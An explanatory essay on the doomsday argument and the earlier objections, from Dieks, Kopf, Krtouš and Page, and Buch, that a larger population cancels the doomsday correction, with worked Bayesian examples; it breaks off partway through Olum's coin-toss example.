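# The arguments before Ken Olum that a larger population cancels the doomsday argument

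## How Leslie and Gott calculated the risk of early extinction

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. About 60 billion people had lived by the end of the twentieth century. If humanity dies out within the next few centuries, we hold a fairly ordinary place in the full sequence of human births, whereas if trillions of people are still to come, we are among the very first. Defenders of the argument conclude that early extinction is more probable than we would otherwise think, because it would make our position unsurprising.

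Ken Olum, a physicist at Tufts University, thought the conclusion mistaken. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) argued that a long-lived humanity contains more people and so gives anyone a better chance of existing at all, and that this exactly cancels the lower chance of being born so early in it. He credited the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks with first discussing the idea, and listed Tomáš Kopf, Pavel Krtouš and Don Page, along with Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, as earlier defenders. All of them were responding to a particular calculation, and their answer makes sense only to readers who know it.

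### Two urns

The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (2007) illustrates the arithmetic in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* with an example adapted from the philosopher John Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000, and you pick an urn without knowing which is which. You draw a ball at random from it, get number 7, and want to know which urn you picked.

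Before the draw, each urn had a probability of 1/2. That is the prior probability: what you give a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, here 1/10 for the small urn and 1/1,000 for the large one. Bayes's rule tells you to multiply the two for each hypothesis and then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

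posterior probability ∝ prior probability × likelihood

The products are 1/20 and 1/2,000, a ratio of 100 to 1, so the posterior probability of the small urn, meaning its probability after you see the ball, is about 99%. If the ball had been numbered 12, the urn would have to be the large one, because the small urn has no such ball and its likelihood would be zero.

The prior matters as much as the draw. Suppose the selection were rigged to give you the large urn 999 times out of 1,000. Drawing number 7 would still multiply the odds that you had the small urn by 100, but the probability would rise only from 0.1% to about 9%.

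In the doomsday argument, birth rank replaces the number on the ball. A person's birth rank is their place in the order of all human births, roughly 60 to 70 billion for people alive when these authors wrote. The urns become possible human histories, some with few people in total and some with many.

### From Carter's lectures to print

Brandon Carter, the astrophysicist who introduced the term "anthropic principle", thought of the argument first. According to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography, he conceived it in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and Leslie published the first exposition in 1989, in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society*. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, describe Leslie as building on Carter's "largely unpublished lectures". The link may have been weaker than that suggests, since *What, Precisely,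 Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* quotes Leslie as "working only from rumours" about Carter's version. Leslie later wrote a long series of papers and a book, *The End of the World* (1996).

Two physicists independently reached similar conclusions. In lectures published in 1989, mostly about the constants of particle physics, Holger Nielsen predicted that humanity would die out or shrink appreciably in number within a few hundred years. Gott published his version in *Nature* in 1993.

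Carter eventually took a position in print in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (2004), where he called Leslie's conclusion "rather obvious" and defended it against the physicist Freeman Dyson. He also pointed out that the conclusion does not require a catastrophe, because a gradual population decline that started fairly soon and lasted a long time would keep the total of future births just as low.

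### Leslie's version: from 5% to 98%

Leslie preferred analogies to equations. In the newspaper article *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) notes that roughly one in ten of all humans who have ever lived are alive now, so if humanity ends within a century or so, we are ordinary. If humanity instead spreads through the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one human in ten million will have lived when we did. Leslie argues that we should be reluctant to think ourselves so exceptional when another hypothesis would make us ordinary.

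The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) turned this into a worked example in *The Doomsday Argument*, and Olum uses the same two populations. In the example, only two histories are possible. Either humanity ends early and 200 billion people live in total, or it lasts much longer and the total is 200 trillion. Before considering your own birth rank, you give the short history a probability of 5% and the long one 95%, based on ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids.

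You are about the 60 billionth human. If you can regard yourself as equally likely to have any position in the sequence of humans, your chance of having this one is 1 in 200 billion on the short history and 1 in 200 trillion on the long one, so your position is 1,000 times as likely on the short history.

| Total number of humans | Prior | Likelihood of your birth rank | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
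|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 5% | 1 in 200 billion | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | about 98% |
| 200 trillion | 95% | 1 in 200 trillion | 4.75 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 2% |

The odds in favour of a short history start at 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 19, a probability of a little over 98%.

Any birth rank below 200 billion gives the same two likelihoods, because a random draw from N people has a 1/N chance of picking any particular person. The argument therefore applies a factor of 1/N, the doomsday correction, to the probability of every history with N people, provided the history is long enough to include you.

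"Early" extinction could still be centuries away. In the 200 billion history, 140 billion people are yet to be born. Bostrom considers a world that levels off at 12 billion people who each live about 80 years, which gives about 150 million births a year. At that rate, the remaining births would take about 930 years. They would take longer with a smaller population or much longer lives, but the correction would be the same, because it depends on how many people are born and not on how long that takes.

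The 98% depends on there being only two possible histories, which Bostrom assumes for simplicity, so it should not be read as a forecast. If a middle history of 2 trillion people is added, with priors of 5%, 45% and 50% from shortest to longest, the same correction raises the short history to about 52% and the middle one to about 47%, and lowers the 200 trillion history to 0.5%. Probability still moves from large populations to small ones, as it must on any spread of priors, but the final probabilities depend on which histories are considered and what priors they are given.

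Leslie claimed that the doomsday argument shifts an estimate of the risk, not that it supplies one. Someone who starts by giving the short history a one in a million chance will still put it at only about one in a thousand after applying the full factor of 1,000. Leslie first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, a "guesstimate" he drew from a survey of dangers from nuclear war to accidents with particle accelerators. With the doomsday argument in view, he raised it to 40%. That multiplies the odds by about 13, a much smaller shift than in the textbook example. He also thought people could improve their prospects by acting on the warning, which would make little sense if the calculation had fixed the date of the end.

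### Gott's version: between 1/39 and 39 times the past

Gott's argument began with a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old and he wondered how long it would stand. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he reasoned that nothing tied his visit to any special moment in the Wall's history, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the life is past and three quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past. At the end of it, the future is a third as long as the past. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

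For the 1993 paper he raised the confidence level to 95%. If your moment of observation is random, the chance is 95% that it falls in the middle 95% of the thing's life, leaving out the first and last 2.5%. Now 2.5% is one fortieth. Someone standing at the beginning of the middle stretch has 1/40 of the life behind them and 39/40 ahead, and someone at its end has 39/40 behind and 1/40 ahead. Hence, with 95% confidence:

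past duration / 39 < future duration < 39 × past duration

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. Gott divides that age by 39 for a lower bound and multiplies it by 39 for an upper bound, and predicts that the species will last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Gott did not think the rule applies everywhere. A wedding guest cannot use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guest came to see it begin. We also cannot use it to predict how long the universe will last, because observers appeared only long after it began. Where there are records of how long similar things last, Gott preferred to use those. He considered the human race a good case for the rule because we have no such records for other intelligent species.

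Gott also tested the formula. On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, he noted the ages of 44 plays and musicals then running in New York. By 2007, when he reported the results, 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. Of the 313 heads of state and government in office that day, the formula had proved right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case open, which is close to the expected 95%. But the limits are very wide. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, compares such a test to checking whether a coin is fair by seeing whether a hundred tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. At the 95% level, the formula predicted that the eight-year-old Berlin Wall would last another ten weeks to 312 years. The same assumption implies that one in forty such barriers lasts more than another 312 years, which Sober doubts.

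### Two draws and one assumption

Gott's rule gives an interval of years from a single number, the age of the thing observed. Leslie compares hypotheses about the total number of people, and he needs a prior probability for each. Gott's derivation does not explicitly include a prior, an omission that Kopf and colleagues, among others, criticized.

Leslie and Gott also differ in what they treat as random. Gott's basic rule treats the present as a random moment in the life of the species, while Leslie treats himself as a random member of it. Sober observes that the two assumptions conflict unless births are spread evenly over human history, which they are far from being. The past century makes up one two-thousandth of 200,000 years, yet about a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. A random person from our past and present is therefore far more likely than a random moment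 to fall in this century.

Bostrom brings Gott's rule closer to Leslie's by measuring time in births instead of years. With 60 billion births so far, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births, and the history with 200 trillion births lies far outside it. Gott himself sometimes counted people instead of years. He put the chance that we will colonise the galaxy at one in a billion, because colonisation would multiply our numbers by about a billion and so place us among the first billionth of all humans.

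Either way, the conclusion rests on treating oneself as the result of a random draw. Leslie wrote that one should think of one's position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". Bostrom stated the idea more exactly and named it the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says that one should reason as if one were a random member of the set of all actual observers. The assumption is a rule for assigning probabilities and doesn't imply that a draw really took place. If there will be N people, the rule tells each person to assign a probability of 1/N to being any particular one of them.

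The assumption that a person's birth rank is random is open to attack. Sober rejects it outright, arguing that our place in time is not the outcome of a sampling process and that we have no reason to assign probabilities as though it were. Kopf and colleagues raise a narrower worry. A reader of their paper presumably knows English, which makes the reader much less likely to be the first human than a later one, so the reader's rank is not independent of the reader's other traits. They do not press the objection, because Leslie had replied that the observer should be picked out by traits unconnected with birth order. They found this plausible, and perhaps even necessary for anyone who reasons this way.

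Most of those who later argued that a larger population cancels the doomsday correction also accepted the likelihood of 1/N, including Olum, who uses it in his own calculation. They disputed the other column of the table, the prior probabilities of 5% and 95%. Leslie's calculation works only if those are the right probabilities for someone who knows that they belong to the history in question but not their place in it.

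## Dieks's objection: a longer human history gives more chances to be born

In *Doomsday, or: The Dangers of Statistics* (*Philosophical Quarterly*, January 1992), Dennis Dieks raised the objection that a longer human history gives anyone more chances to be born. Olum later took up this objection. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, calls it "Dieks's reply" and describes it as two shifts in probability that cancel each other.

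In the example with 200 billion and 200 trillion people, the long history has 1,000 times as many births, so the reply multiplies the odds of the long history by 1,000 before birth rank is taken into account. In general, it multiplies the probability of a history by N, the number of people in it. This factor is the population weight. Leslie's calculation has no such factor.

### What the 1992 paper contained

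Bostrom agrees with Olum that Dieks was first, but wrote in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) that Dieks had noted the cancellation without seriously trying to give an independent reason for the population weight. In an annotated list of papers, also titled *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom adds that the 1992 paper did not explain the idea very clearly or include the calculation showing that the cancellation is exact. Kopf, Krtouš and Page supplied that calculation in 1994. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book, Bostrom found a 1999 manuscript by Dieks more explicit.

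According to the same chapter, the 1992 paper makes a second objection, that we can make the doomsday shift as small as we like by considering more hypotheses about humanity's final size. Bostrom answers that this reasoning would defeat any forecast of extinction. For example, it would have let someone frightened by the Cuban missile crisis calm down by considering larger possible populations.

Leslie also stated the "more chances" objection, in order to rebut it, in *Time and the Anthropic Principle*, which *Mind* published in July 1992, six months after Dieks's paper. But the reference list of Leslie's *Anthropic Prediction* (1994) shows that he wrote the *Mind* article for a meeting in Leningrad in November 1990, so he may have thought of the objection before he read Dieks. He may also have added it later, since he had read Dieks by January 1992, when his reply, *Doomsday Revisited* (Leslie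 1992), appeared immediately after Dieks's paper in the same issue of the *Philosophical Quarterly*. The dates show that Dieks published the objection first, but not who thought of it first.

### Forgetting the date

Leslie used a thought experiment called the amnesia chamber to show how someone who does not know their birth rank should reason. In Bostrom's account of it, you are alone in a room and have forgotten when you live. You think it equally probable that few or many people will ever exist. If you learned that your rank was too high for the smaller population, you would be certain of the larger one. So if you learn instead that your rank fits both, the smaller population must become more probable, because consistent probabilities do not let you expect in advance that the evidence can only move you toward the larger one.

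Dieks accepts that learning the date produces this shift, but disputes the probability it starts from. The 5% for a short history came from people who knew what year it was. Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, argues that we can use such probabilities for prediction only because we know that we live now, a certain time before the events they refer to. If you have forgotten the date, you no longer know whether those events are in your future or your past, so you cannot use the 5% while you are in the chamber.

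You can work backwards to find what you should believe before you learn your birth rank. Ranks up to 200 billion are possible in both histories, and higher ranks only in the long one. Suppose you keep the ratio of 5 to 95 for each rank that is possible in both, and treat all the ranks within a history as equally likely. The short history then gets a weight of 5 × 200 billion and the long one 95 × 200 trillion, so the odds of the short history are 1 to 19,000. Learning that you are the 60 billionth human raises those odds by a factor of 1,000, to 1 to 19, which brings the probability of the short history back to 5%.

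| Probability of the short history | Birth rank unknown | Birth rank known |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie's reasoning | 5% | about 98% |
| Dieks's reasoning | about 0.005% | 5% |

Both rows obey Bayes's rule and use the same likelihoods. They differ only in which column holds the ordinary estimate, and anyone who does the calculation has to choose one. That is why Dieks (2001), in *The Probability of Doom*, calls the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective". The argument relates the probability before you know the date to the probability afterwards, but it does not supply either number.

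### Do ordinary estimates already include the date?

Leslie supposes that you give a 1% probability to humanity's ending by 2100, and says that this is your estimate "prior to considering your observed temporal position". If the chance of finding yourself in the 1990s is 10% for a short-lived humanity and 0.1% for a long-lived one, taking that position into account raises the 1% to slightly more than 50%.

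His model is a lottery. A hat holds either ten names or a thousand, including yours, and you put the probability of ten at 2%. Your name is among the first three drawn, which raises that probability to about 67%. The 2% is a prior because you chose it before the draw, whereas everyone who has estimated the risk of extinction already knew which century they lived in.

Bostrom replies that it does not matter when you acquired a piece of evidence, only whether you have taken it fully into account. People who had never heard of the doomsday argument knew the date but did not realise that it was evidence about the length of human history.

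He proposed a test for such oversights in a mailing-list debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose you forget the hour of your birth, spread your belief over the possible hours, and then learn the hour again. You should return to your original beliefs. If you don't, you had overlooked something, and the doomsday argument is supposed to reveal an oversight of this kind. Hanson saw no mismatch between the earlier and later beliefs, and thought Dieks had reasonably calculated what a person with amnesia should believe. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Doomsday Example*, answered that Dieks's calculation assumes that being an observer is evidence that there are many observers. Bostrom had not believed this beforehand, though he allowed that Hanson might have.

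But hardly anyone has a settled view about how long humanity will last that leaves open whether they live in the Stone Age or the year 50,000. People do have evidence about present dangers, so it is reasonable to start, as Dieks does, from an estimate made knowing the date and work back to the one they would make without knowing it. This does not prove him right, because someone could know the facts behind the first estimate without knowing the date. An estimate of the risk of nuclear war, for example, rests on facts about the late twentieth century, such as how many weapons there were, and a person could know all of them without knowing that they live in that century. Leslie can say that the estimate uses only those facts, and that "I am alive then" is further evidence. Dieks has to say that an estimate made by someone who knows the date already takes that evidence into account.

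Dieks's later paper, whose final version appeared in *Synthese* in 2007, applies the same analysis to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes without knowing the day, "halfers" say she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. If she then learns that it is Monday, Bayes's rule raises the thirder's probability for heads from 1/3 to 1/2 and the halfer's from 1/2 to 2/3.

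Heads corresponds to a short human history, and Monday to an early birth rank. A thirder who learns that it is Monday gives heads a probability of 1/2. A halfer who learns the same thing raises her probability for heads from 1/2 to 2/3, just as the doomsday argument raises the probability of a short history. Dieks holds that halfers ought to believe doom is imminent, but he thinks they are wrong. Their position looks worst if the experimenters wait until Monday night to toss the coin, since a halfer who knows that it is Monday then gives 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed.

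Leslie conceded that it could be wrong to treat future people like names left in a hat if humanity's survival depends on chance events still to come. There would then be no fact yet about how many people there will be, whereas there is already a fact about how many names are left in the hat. He thought the doomsday argument would still count heavily against anyone confident that humanity would last many thousands of years, because such a person must already think that chance is unlikely to prevent it.

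### Souls waiting for bodies

Leslie answered the objection in 1992 by denying that we had been souls waiting for bodies. If we had been, more bodies would have given each soul a better chance of getting one. Without waiting souls, more births would have meant more people, but would not have given any of us a better chance of being born.

In an example of Bostrom's, 303 people are asleep in four tall buildings. Three of the buildings hold 100 people each, one to a floor, and the fourth holds three people, on its lowest floors. An experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. If you wake up, the probability that you are in a 100-person building is 300/303, or 99%. If you then find that you are on the second floor, it falls to 75%, which was the chance that the experimenter would pick such a building. A doomsday calculation would have started from 75%, and learning your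 floor would have lowered it to 8%. Weighting by population is clearly correct here, because all 303 people exist and you might not have been woken.

Now suppose that God tosses a coin once in an otherwise empty universe, and creates ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. Leslie thought that the people created should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the other group never exists and so nobody could have discovered that they had not been created. But if God tosses the coin a thousand times, Leslie agreed that you most probably come from a toss that landed heads, because most of the people who actually exist do.

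The same holds for species. Suppose we knew that a million species would each have 200 billion members and another million would each have 200 trillion. Being human would make it probable that ours was one of the large species, and being born early would cancel that. Bostrom accepts this calculation and says that Dieks was the first to point it out. Leslie considered a similar case with two human races, one ending in 2100 and the other lasting immensely longer. He replied that in such a universe you should have expected to live after 2100 in the longer-lasting race, and since you do not, the universe is probably not like that. His reply gives a reason to doubt that both races exist, but if we knew that they did, the cancellation would still hold.

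So Leslie's complaint applies where only one human history is real. It is a good answer to the phrase "more chances to be born", which suggests a queue of people waiting to exist. But it does not answer the argument from the forgotten date, because in the single coin toss both Leslie's and Dieks's probabilities can be calculated without considering anyone who fails to exist. Suppose the people God creates are numbered in order of creation, and you learn that you are number one. On Leslie's view, the probability of heads then falls from 1/2 to 1/11. On Dieks's reasoning, the probability is 1/2 for someone who knows their number, and a person who forgets it should raise the probability of heads to 10/11.

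Defenders of the doomsday argument also deny that their reasoning requires souls. When Hanson complained about talk of having been some other human, Bostrom answered that this was "only shorthand" for forgetting facts about oneself (quoted in Hanson's *Re: Doomsday Example*, 1998). Bostrom also says that the self-sampling assumption involves no "time-travelling stochastic stork". The population weight, too, can be just a rule for assigning probabilities. In a note to his 1996 paper, Bostrom states a weaker version of it, that the world is more likely beforehand to contain many observers than few, and says that this has the same effect without any particular view of why it is true. Hanson directed the complaint about souls at the doomsday argument's defenders instead. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* quotes him as finding it hard to justify sampling from intelligent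 observers "outside a religious image" involving souls.

### Whether the reply needs the self-indication assumption

Without the souls, the population weight still needs a justification. One candidate is the self-indication assumption (SIA), Bostrom's name for the rule that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. Dieks says he does not need it, because the drastic change in your beliefs when you forget the date follows without it. In his notes to *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom calls Dieks "a closet supporter of SIA" who "would vigorously deny that". Monton, who defends the reply, also says that it relies on SIA.

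Bostrom is right about the numbers, since the self-indication assumption gives the same odds of 1 to 19,000 for a person who has forgotten their birth rank. But Dieks reaches them from a different premise, that the ordinary estimate belongs to someone who knows the date, and he does not have to treat existence as evidence.

Dieks's argument also applies to fewer cases. It starts from an estimate made by someone who knows their birth rank, then supposes that they forget it. As Bostrom points out, if there are intelligent species elsewhere, we may have no idea of our rank among all observers, and we can't forget a rank we never knew. Anyone who wants to favour a universe with more observers, and not just a longer human history, has to argue that existing is itself evidence for it.

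## How Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed that the two corrections cancel

Dieks started with the estimate of someone who knows the date and worked back to the one they would make without knowing it. Kopf, Krtouš and Page, physicists at the University of Alberta, worked in the opposite direction. In their 1994 paper they start with the probability of each possible human history, calculate how likely an observer is to belong to it, and then bring in birth rank. They do not cite Dieks, and they report finding the objection in Leslie's work only after formulating it themselves. They lightly revised the text on 21 December 2012.

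### Two priors for the same history

The calculation depends on the distinction between two prior probabilities. The prior for the history, P₀(N), is the probability that human history contains N people, without assuming that the observer is one of them. The prior for a history containing the observer, P(N), is the probability that the observer belongs to a human history with N people, before the observer learns their birth rank. Both are conditional on at least one human existing.

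Kopf and colleagues accept the doomsday correction, which divides P(N) by N. But they think it more natural to start from P₀(N), because a theory that gave the probability of each possible human history would give P₀(N) directly. They make two assumptions to get from P₀(N) to the final probability.

Assumption 1 is that in a history of N people, the observer has the same probability, 1/N, of having any birth rank from 1 to N, as in Leslie's calculation. Only the observer's rank has to be random, not their other characteristics.

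Assumption 2, the population weight, is that P(N) is proportional to N × P₀(N). It comes from a simple case in which two histories are equally probable and the observer is equally likely to be any of the people in either one. If one history has ten times as many people, the observer is ten times as likely to belong to it.

### The proof

To make the weighted probabilities add up to one, divide them by their sum, E₀. This sum is also the expected number of people in a human history:

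P(N) = N × P₀(N) / E₀

Now multiply by 1/N, the probability of having a particular birth rank in a history of that length:

probability of a history of N people and this rank = (N × P₀(N) / E₀) × (1/N) = P₀(N) / E₀

The factor of N cancels for every history long enough to include the observer's rank, and shorter histories get zero. E₀ is the same for all the histories that remain, so it disappears when you rescale the results to add up to one. This leaves P₀(N), with the histories that are too short removed.

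In the example with 200 billion and 200 trillion people, suppose that P₀(N) is 5% for 200 billion and 95% for 200 trillion. E₀ is then about 190 trillion people.

| Step | 200 billion people | 200 trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| P₀(N) | 5% | 95% |
| N × P₀(N) | 10 billion | 190 trillion |
| P(N) | about 0.005% | about 99.995% |
| P(N) × 1/N | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Posterior | 5% | 95% |

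The population weight lowers the short history from 5% to about 0.005%, and the birth rank brings it back to 5%. Both histories are long enough to include the 60 billionth human, so the cut-off removes neither. If there were also a history of 50 billion people, with priors of 20%, 4% and 76% from shortest to longest, your rank would rule out the shortest. The other two would rise to 5% and 95%, with their ratio unchanged.

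The proof needs E₀ to be finite. Suppose P₀(N) falls as 1/N² and N has no upper limit. Then N × P₀(N) falls only as 1/N, and the sum of 1/N over all whole numbers is infinite, so P(N) cannot be made to add up to one. Bostrom avoids this problem in his short version of the proof by assuming a largest possible population.

### Two roads

Kopf and colleagues illustrate the proof with two north-south roads, one much longer than the other. For example, the short road might have 10 houses and the long one 1,000.

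If you choose a road by tossing a coin, each road has a probability P₀ of 1/2. If you instead choose a house at random from all 1,010, the probability P that it is on the short road is 10/1,010, or about 1%.

You then learn that your house is the seventh from the north end. The likelihood of this is 1/10 on the short road and 1/1,000 on the long one:

- short road: 10/1,010 × 1/10 = 1/1,010
- long road: 1,000/1,010 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,010

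The two are equal, so the probability of each road is 1/2 again. You can get the same answer by counting, since there are only two seventh houses, one on each road.

The cancellation also holds for unequal priors. In a town with 5 short roads and 95 long ones, only about one house in 1,900 is on a short road. But 5 of the 100 seventh houses are on short roads, so learning that yours is a seventh house raises the probability that you live on a short road to 5%.

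If you toss a coin to choose the road and then pick a house at random from that road, you get the doomsday answer, a 99% probability for the short road. This is the same as picking one of two urns and drawing a ball from it. We cannot tell from the algebra which way of picking a house is more like being born into a human history. Both roads exist, whereas Leslie objected to treating people who might have existed as though they had been waiting for a place.

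### A weaker assumption

Because Assumption 1 is unrealistic for observers such as readers of English, Kopf and colleagues show that they can replace Assumptions 1 and 2 with a weaker one. Assumption 3 is that the length of the history and the observer's rank are independent, except that the rank cannot exceed the length:

probability of a history of N people and this rank = P₀(N) × p₀(rank)

Here p₀ is the probability of having a given rank in any history long enough to include it. Under Assumptions 1 and 2, it equals 1/E₀ for every rank. Under Assumption 3, it can vary with rank, and might be tiny for the first thousand humans and much larger for the 60 billionth. Once you know your rank, though, the same p₀ multiplies the probability of every remaining history. It cancels when you rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, so the result is again P₀(N) with the histories too short to include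 your rank removed.

This makes the result more general but does little to persuade anyone who doubts it. Kopf and colleagues call the result an "obvious consequence" of Assumption 3, and anyone who thinks that an early rank is evidence for a short history already rejects that assumption. The assumption also fails for some observers. People who know about nuclear weapons are much more likely to be near the 100 billionth human than near the first, and those weapons make a very long history less likely.

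### How much the doomsday correction matters without the weight

Someone who rejects Assumption 2 and starts from P(N) still has to apply the doomsday correction. Kopf and colleagues examined how much difference the correction would make if P(N) were proportional to 1/Nˢ up to some maximum population. The larger s is, the faster the probability falls as N increases. They note that such a distribution could arise if the population grew exponentially until a disaster struck at a random time, but they use it only as an illustration.

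Their formulas give the following expected totals for the 60 billionth human if the maximum is 200 trillion. The totals in the middle column reflect only the removal of histories too short to include that person, and those in the last column also reflect the doomsday correction.

| P(N) proportional to | Expected total, short histories removed | Expected total, with doomsday correction |
|---|---|---|
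| 1/N³ | 120 billion | 90 billion |
| 1/N¹·⁵ | 3.5 trillion | 180 billion |
| 1/N⁰·⁵ | 68 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| N | 133 trillion | 100 trillion |

In the top row, the prior already implies an early end, and the correction only brings it somewhat closer. In the bottom row, the prior gives so much weight to large populations that the correction hardly matters. The correction greatly reduces the expected total only when s is between about 0 and 2, and it turns a forecast of a long future into one of a short future only when s is between 1 and 2. In the third row, it divides the total by about 20, but that still leaves more than 50 times as many people as have lived so far.

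These limits apply only to priors of this shape. In the example with two possible histories, the same correction raises a 5% probability to 98%.

### What the proof leaves open

Kopf and colleagues write that they "cannot claim to have proved that the doomsday argument is absolutely wrong", but they claim that it is unnecessary for anyone who starts from P₀(N). Leslie could accept all the algebra and reply that 5% is his value for P(N), or that Assumption 2 is false. The paper does not address that dispute. Carter, Leslie and Gott all sent long responses to a draft, and neither side changed its mind.

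The paper does not predict a long future either, and it lists many reasons why human history might end soon, including disease, pollution, dwindling resources and human aggression. If P₀(N) falls as 1/N³, for instance, the 60 billionth human should expect about 120 billion humans in total, even though the two corrections cancel. At 150 million births a year, the remaining 60 billion births would take 400 years.

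### The same cancellation for durations

P. Buch raised a similar objection to Gott's rule, which predicts how long something will last from its present age, in a letter that *Nature* published in March 1994. According to Olum, Buch pointed out that Gott had given no prior probabilities for different lifetimes and had ignored the fact that long-lasting things are more likely to exist when someone looks.

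Gott replied in the same issue that the appropriate prior for a lifetime T was proportional to 1/T. This prior gives the same probability to a lifetime of 1 to 10 years as to one of 10 to 100 years. The likelihood of finding the thing at its present age is also proportional to 1/T, so the posterior is proportional to 1/T². The chance that the total lifetime is more than 40 times the present age, Gott's upper limit, is therefore 1/40.

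Buch thought a prior proportional to 1/T was unreasonable because it does not add up to one if lifetimes can be arbitrarily long or short. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, sides with Gott on this point because the posterior does add up to one. Olum objects that even with cut-offs, the prior is absurd for ordinary things. With Gott's suggested upper limit of 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years, the chance that the newly built Berlin Wall would last between 1 and 100,000 years would have been about one in a million.

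Buch's other point is that you are more likely to come across things that last longer. Suppose equal numbers of one-year and ten-year shops open at random times. On any given day, ten times as many ten-year shops as one-year shops are open, so if you come across a shop without knowing its age, the odds are 10 to 1 that it is a ten-year shop. If you then learn that it opened about six months ago, the odds return to 1 to 1, because a one-year shop is ten times as likely to be at that age when you find it. In general, the chance of finding a thing in existence is proportional to its lifetime T, and the chance of then finding it at a particular age is proportional to 1/T, so the two factors cancel. Its age therefore only rules out shorter lifetimes.

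Radioactive decay is a good test because physicists know the correct prior. A nucleus does not wear out, so its chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however old it is. Olum takes the case from Buch. If you found a nucleus in your laboratory and could trace its history, knowing its age would not help you predict how much longer it would last.

Excited atoms can decay in the same way, and Caves gives figures for one with an average lifetime of 20 minutes that has already lasted 15. The chance that it will last at least another hour is about 5%, but Gott's rule gives 20%. If you start from the correct prior and apply the factor 1/T without the factor T, you get about 1.5%. Gott replied to Buch that the rule was not meant for cases where the decay rate is known.

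Olum credits Buch with the factor T and takes its name, the "anthropic factor", from Buch's letter, but Caves says that Buch's calculation leaves it out. Buch may have raised the second objection without including it in the calculation.

In a sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves argues that the factor T is "not optional" for anyone who assumes that things begin at random times. With that factor, Gott's predictions need a prior proportional to 1/T² instead of 1/T. Caves agrees that Gott's rule holds for something of unknown age, but says that the rule cannot then predict anything.

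Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott answered that he did not bet, and that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the list. By 2008 all six had died.

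Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, point out that Gott's prior might describe only things that exist now, instead of everything of that kind that ever exists. On that reading, the prior already includes the factor T, so applying 1/T to it is correct and the second objection does not apply. They think this reading is reasonable when we know nothing about how long such things last, but they do not think rationality requires it.

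Whether a prior is taken as P(N) or P₀(N) can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose the total number of humans is at most 200 trillion, and its prior is proportional to 1/N. The 60 billionth human should then give a 70% probability to a total below 200 billion if that prior is P(N), but only 15% if it is P₀(N). Kopf and colleagues thought such a prior was more natural for P₀(N).

### Applying one factor without the other

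People can easily get the calculation wrong by using only one factor. Someone who starts with a P₀ of 5% for the short history and applies only the population weight gets a probability of 0.005% for early extinction, but this leaves out the evidence of their birth rank, which they know. Someone who applies only the doomsday correction gets 98%, because they have treated P₀(N) as if it were P(N). Anyone who thinks, like Dieks, that the 5% already takes the date into account should apply neither factor.

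Bostrom likens using only one factor to stopping halfway across a street, where either side is safe but you get run over in the middle. He was sceptical of the population weight. He suggested that it might be better to teach people that the weight is wrong, since most would never make the doomsday correction and would be left with the weight alone.

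## Whether one's own existence is evidence for a large population, and what Olum added

By the late 1990s, the people in this debate agreed that a factor of N cancels a factor of 1/N, but they disagreed about whether there was any reason to apply the factor of N.

They also agreed about cases in which a small and a large population both exist. Olum imagines that God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 and, separately, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. As with the houses on two roads, you should be 99% confident that you belong to the large group before you see your room number, and your confidence should drop to 50% if the number is between 1 and 10. Leslie and Bostrom accept this, since applying the weight is just counting people when both groups are real.

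### One coin, two answers

Now suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates only one of the groups, the ten people if it lands heads and the thousand if it lands tails. You again find that your room number is between 1 and 10.

Leslie and Bostrom start from the fact that the coin is fair, so heads has a probability of 1/2 before you look at the number. A low number is certain if the coin landed heads and has a 1/100 chance if it landed tails, so seeing a low number multiplies the odds of heads by 100. The probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

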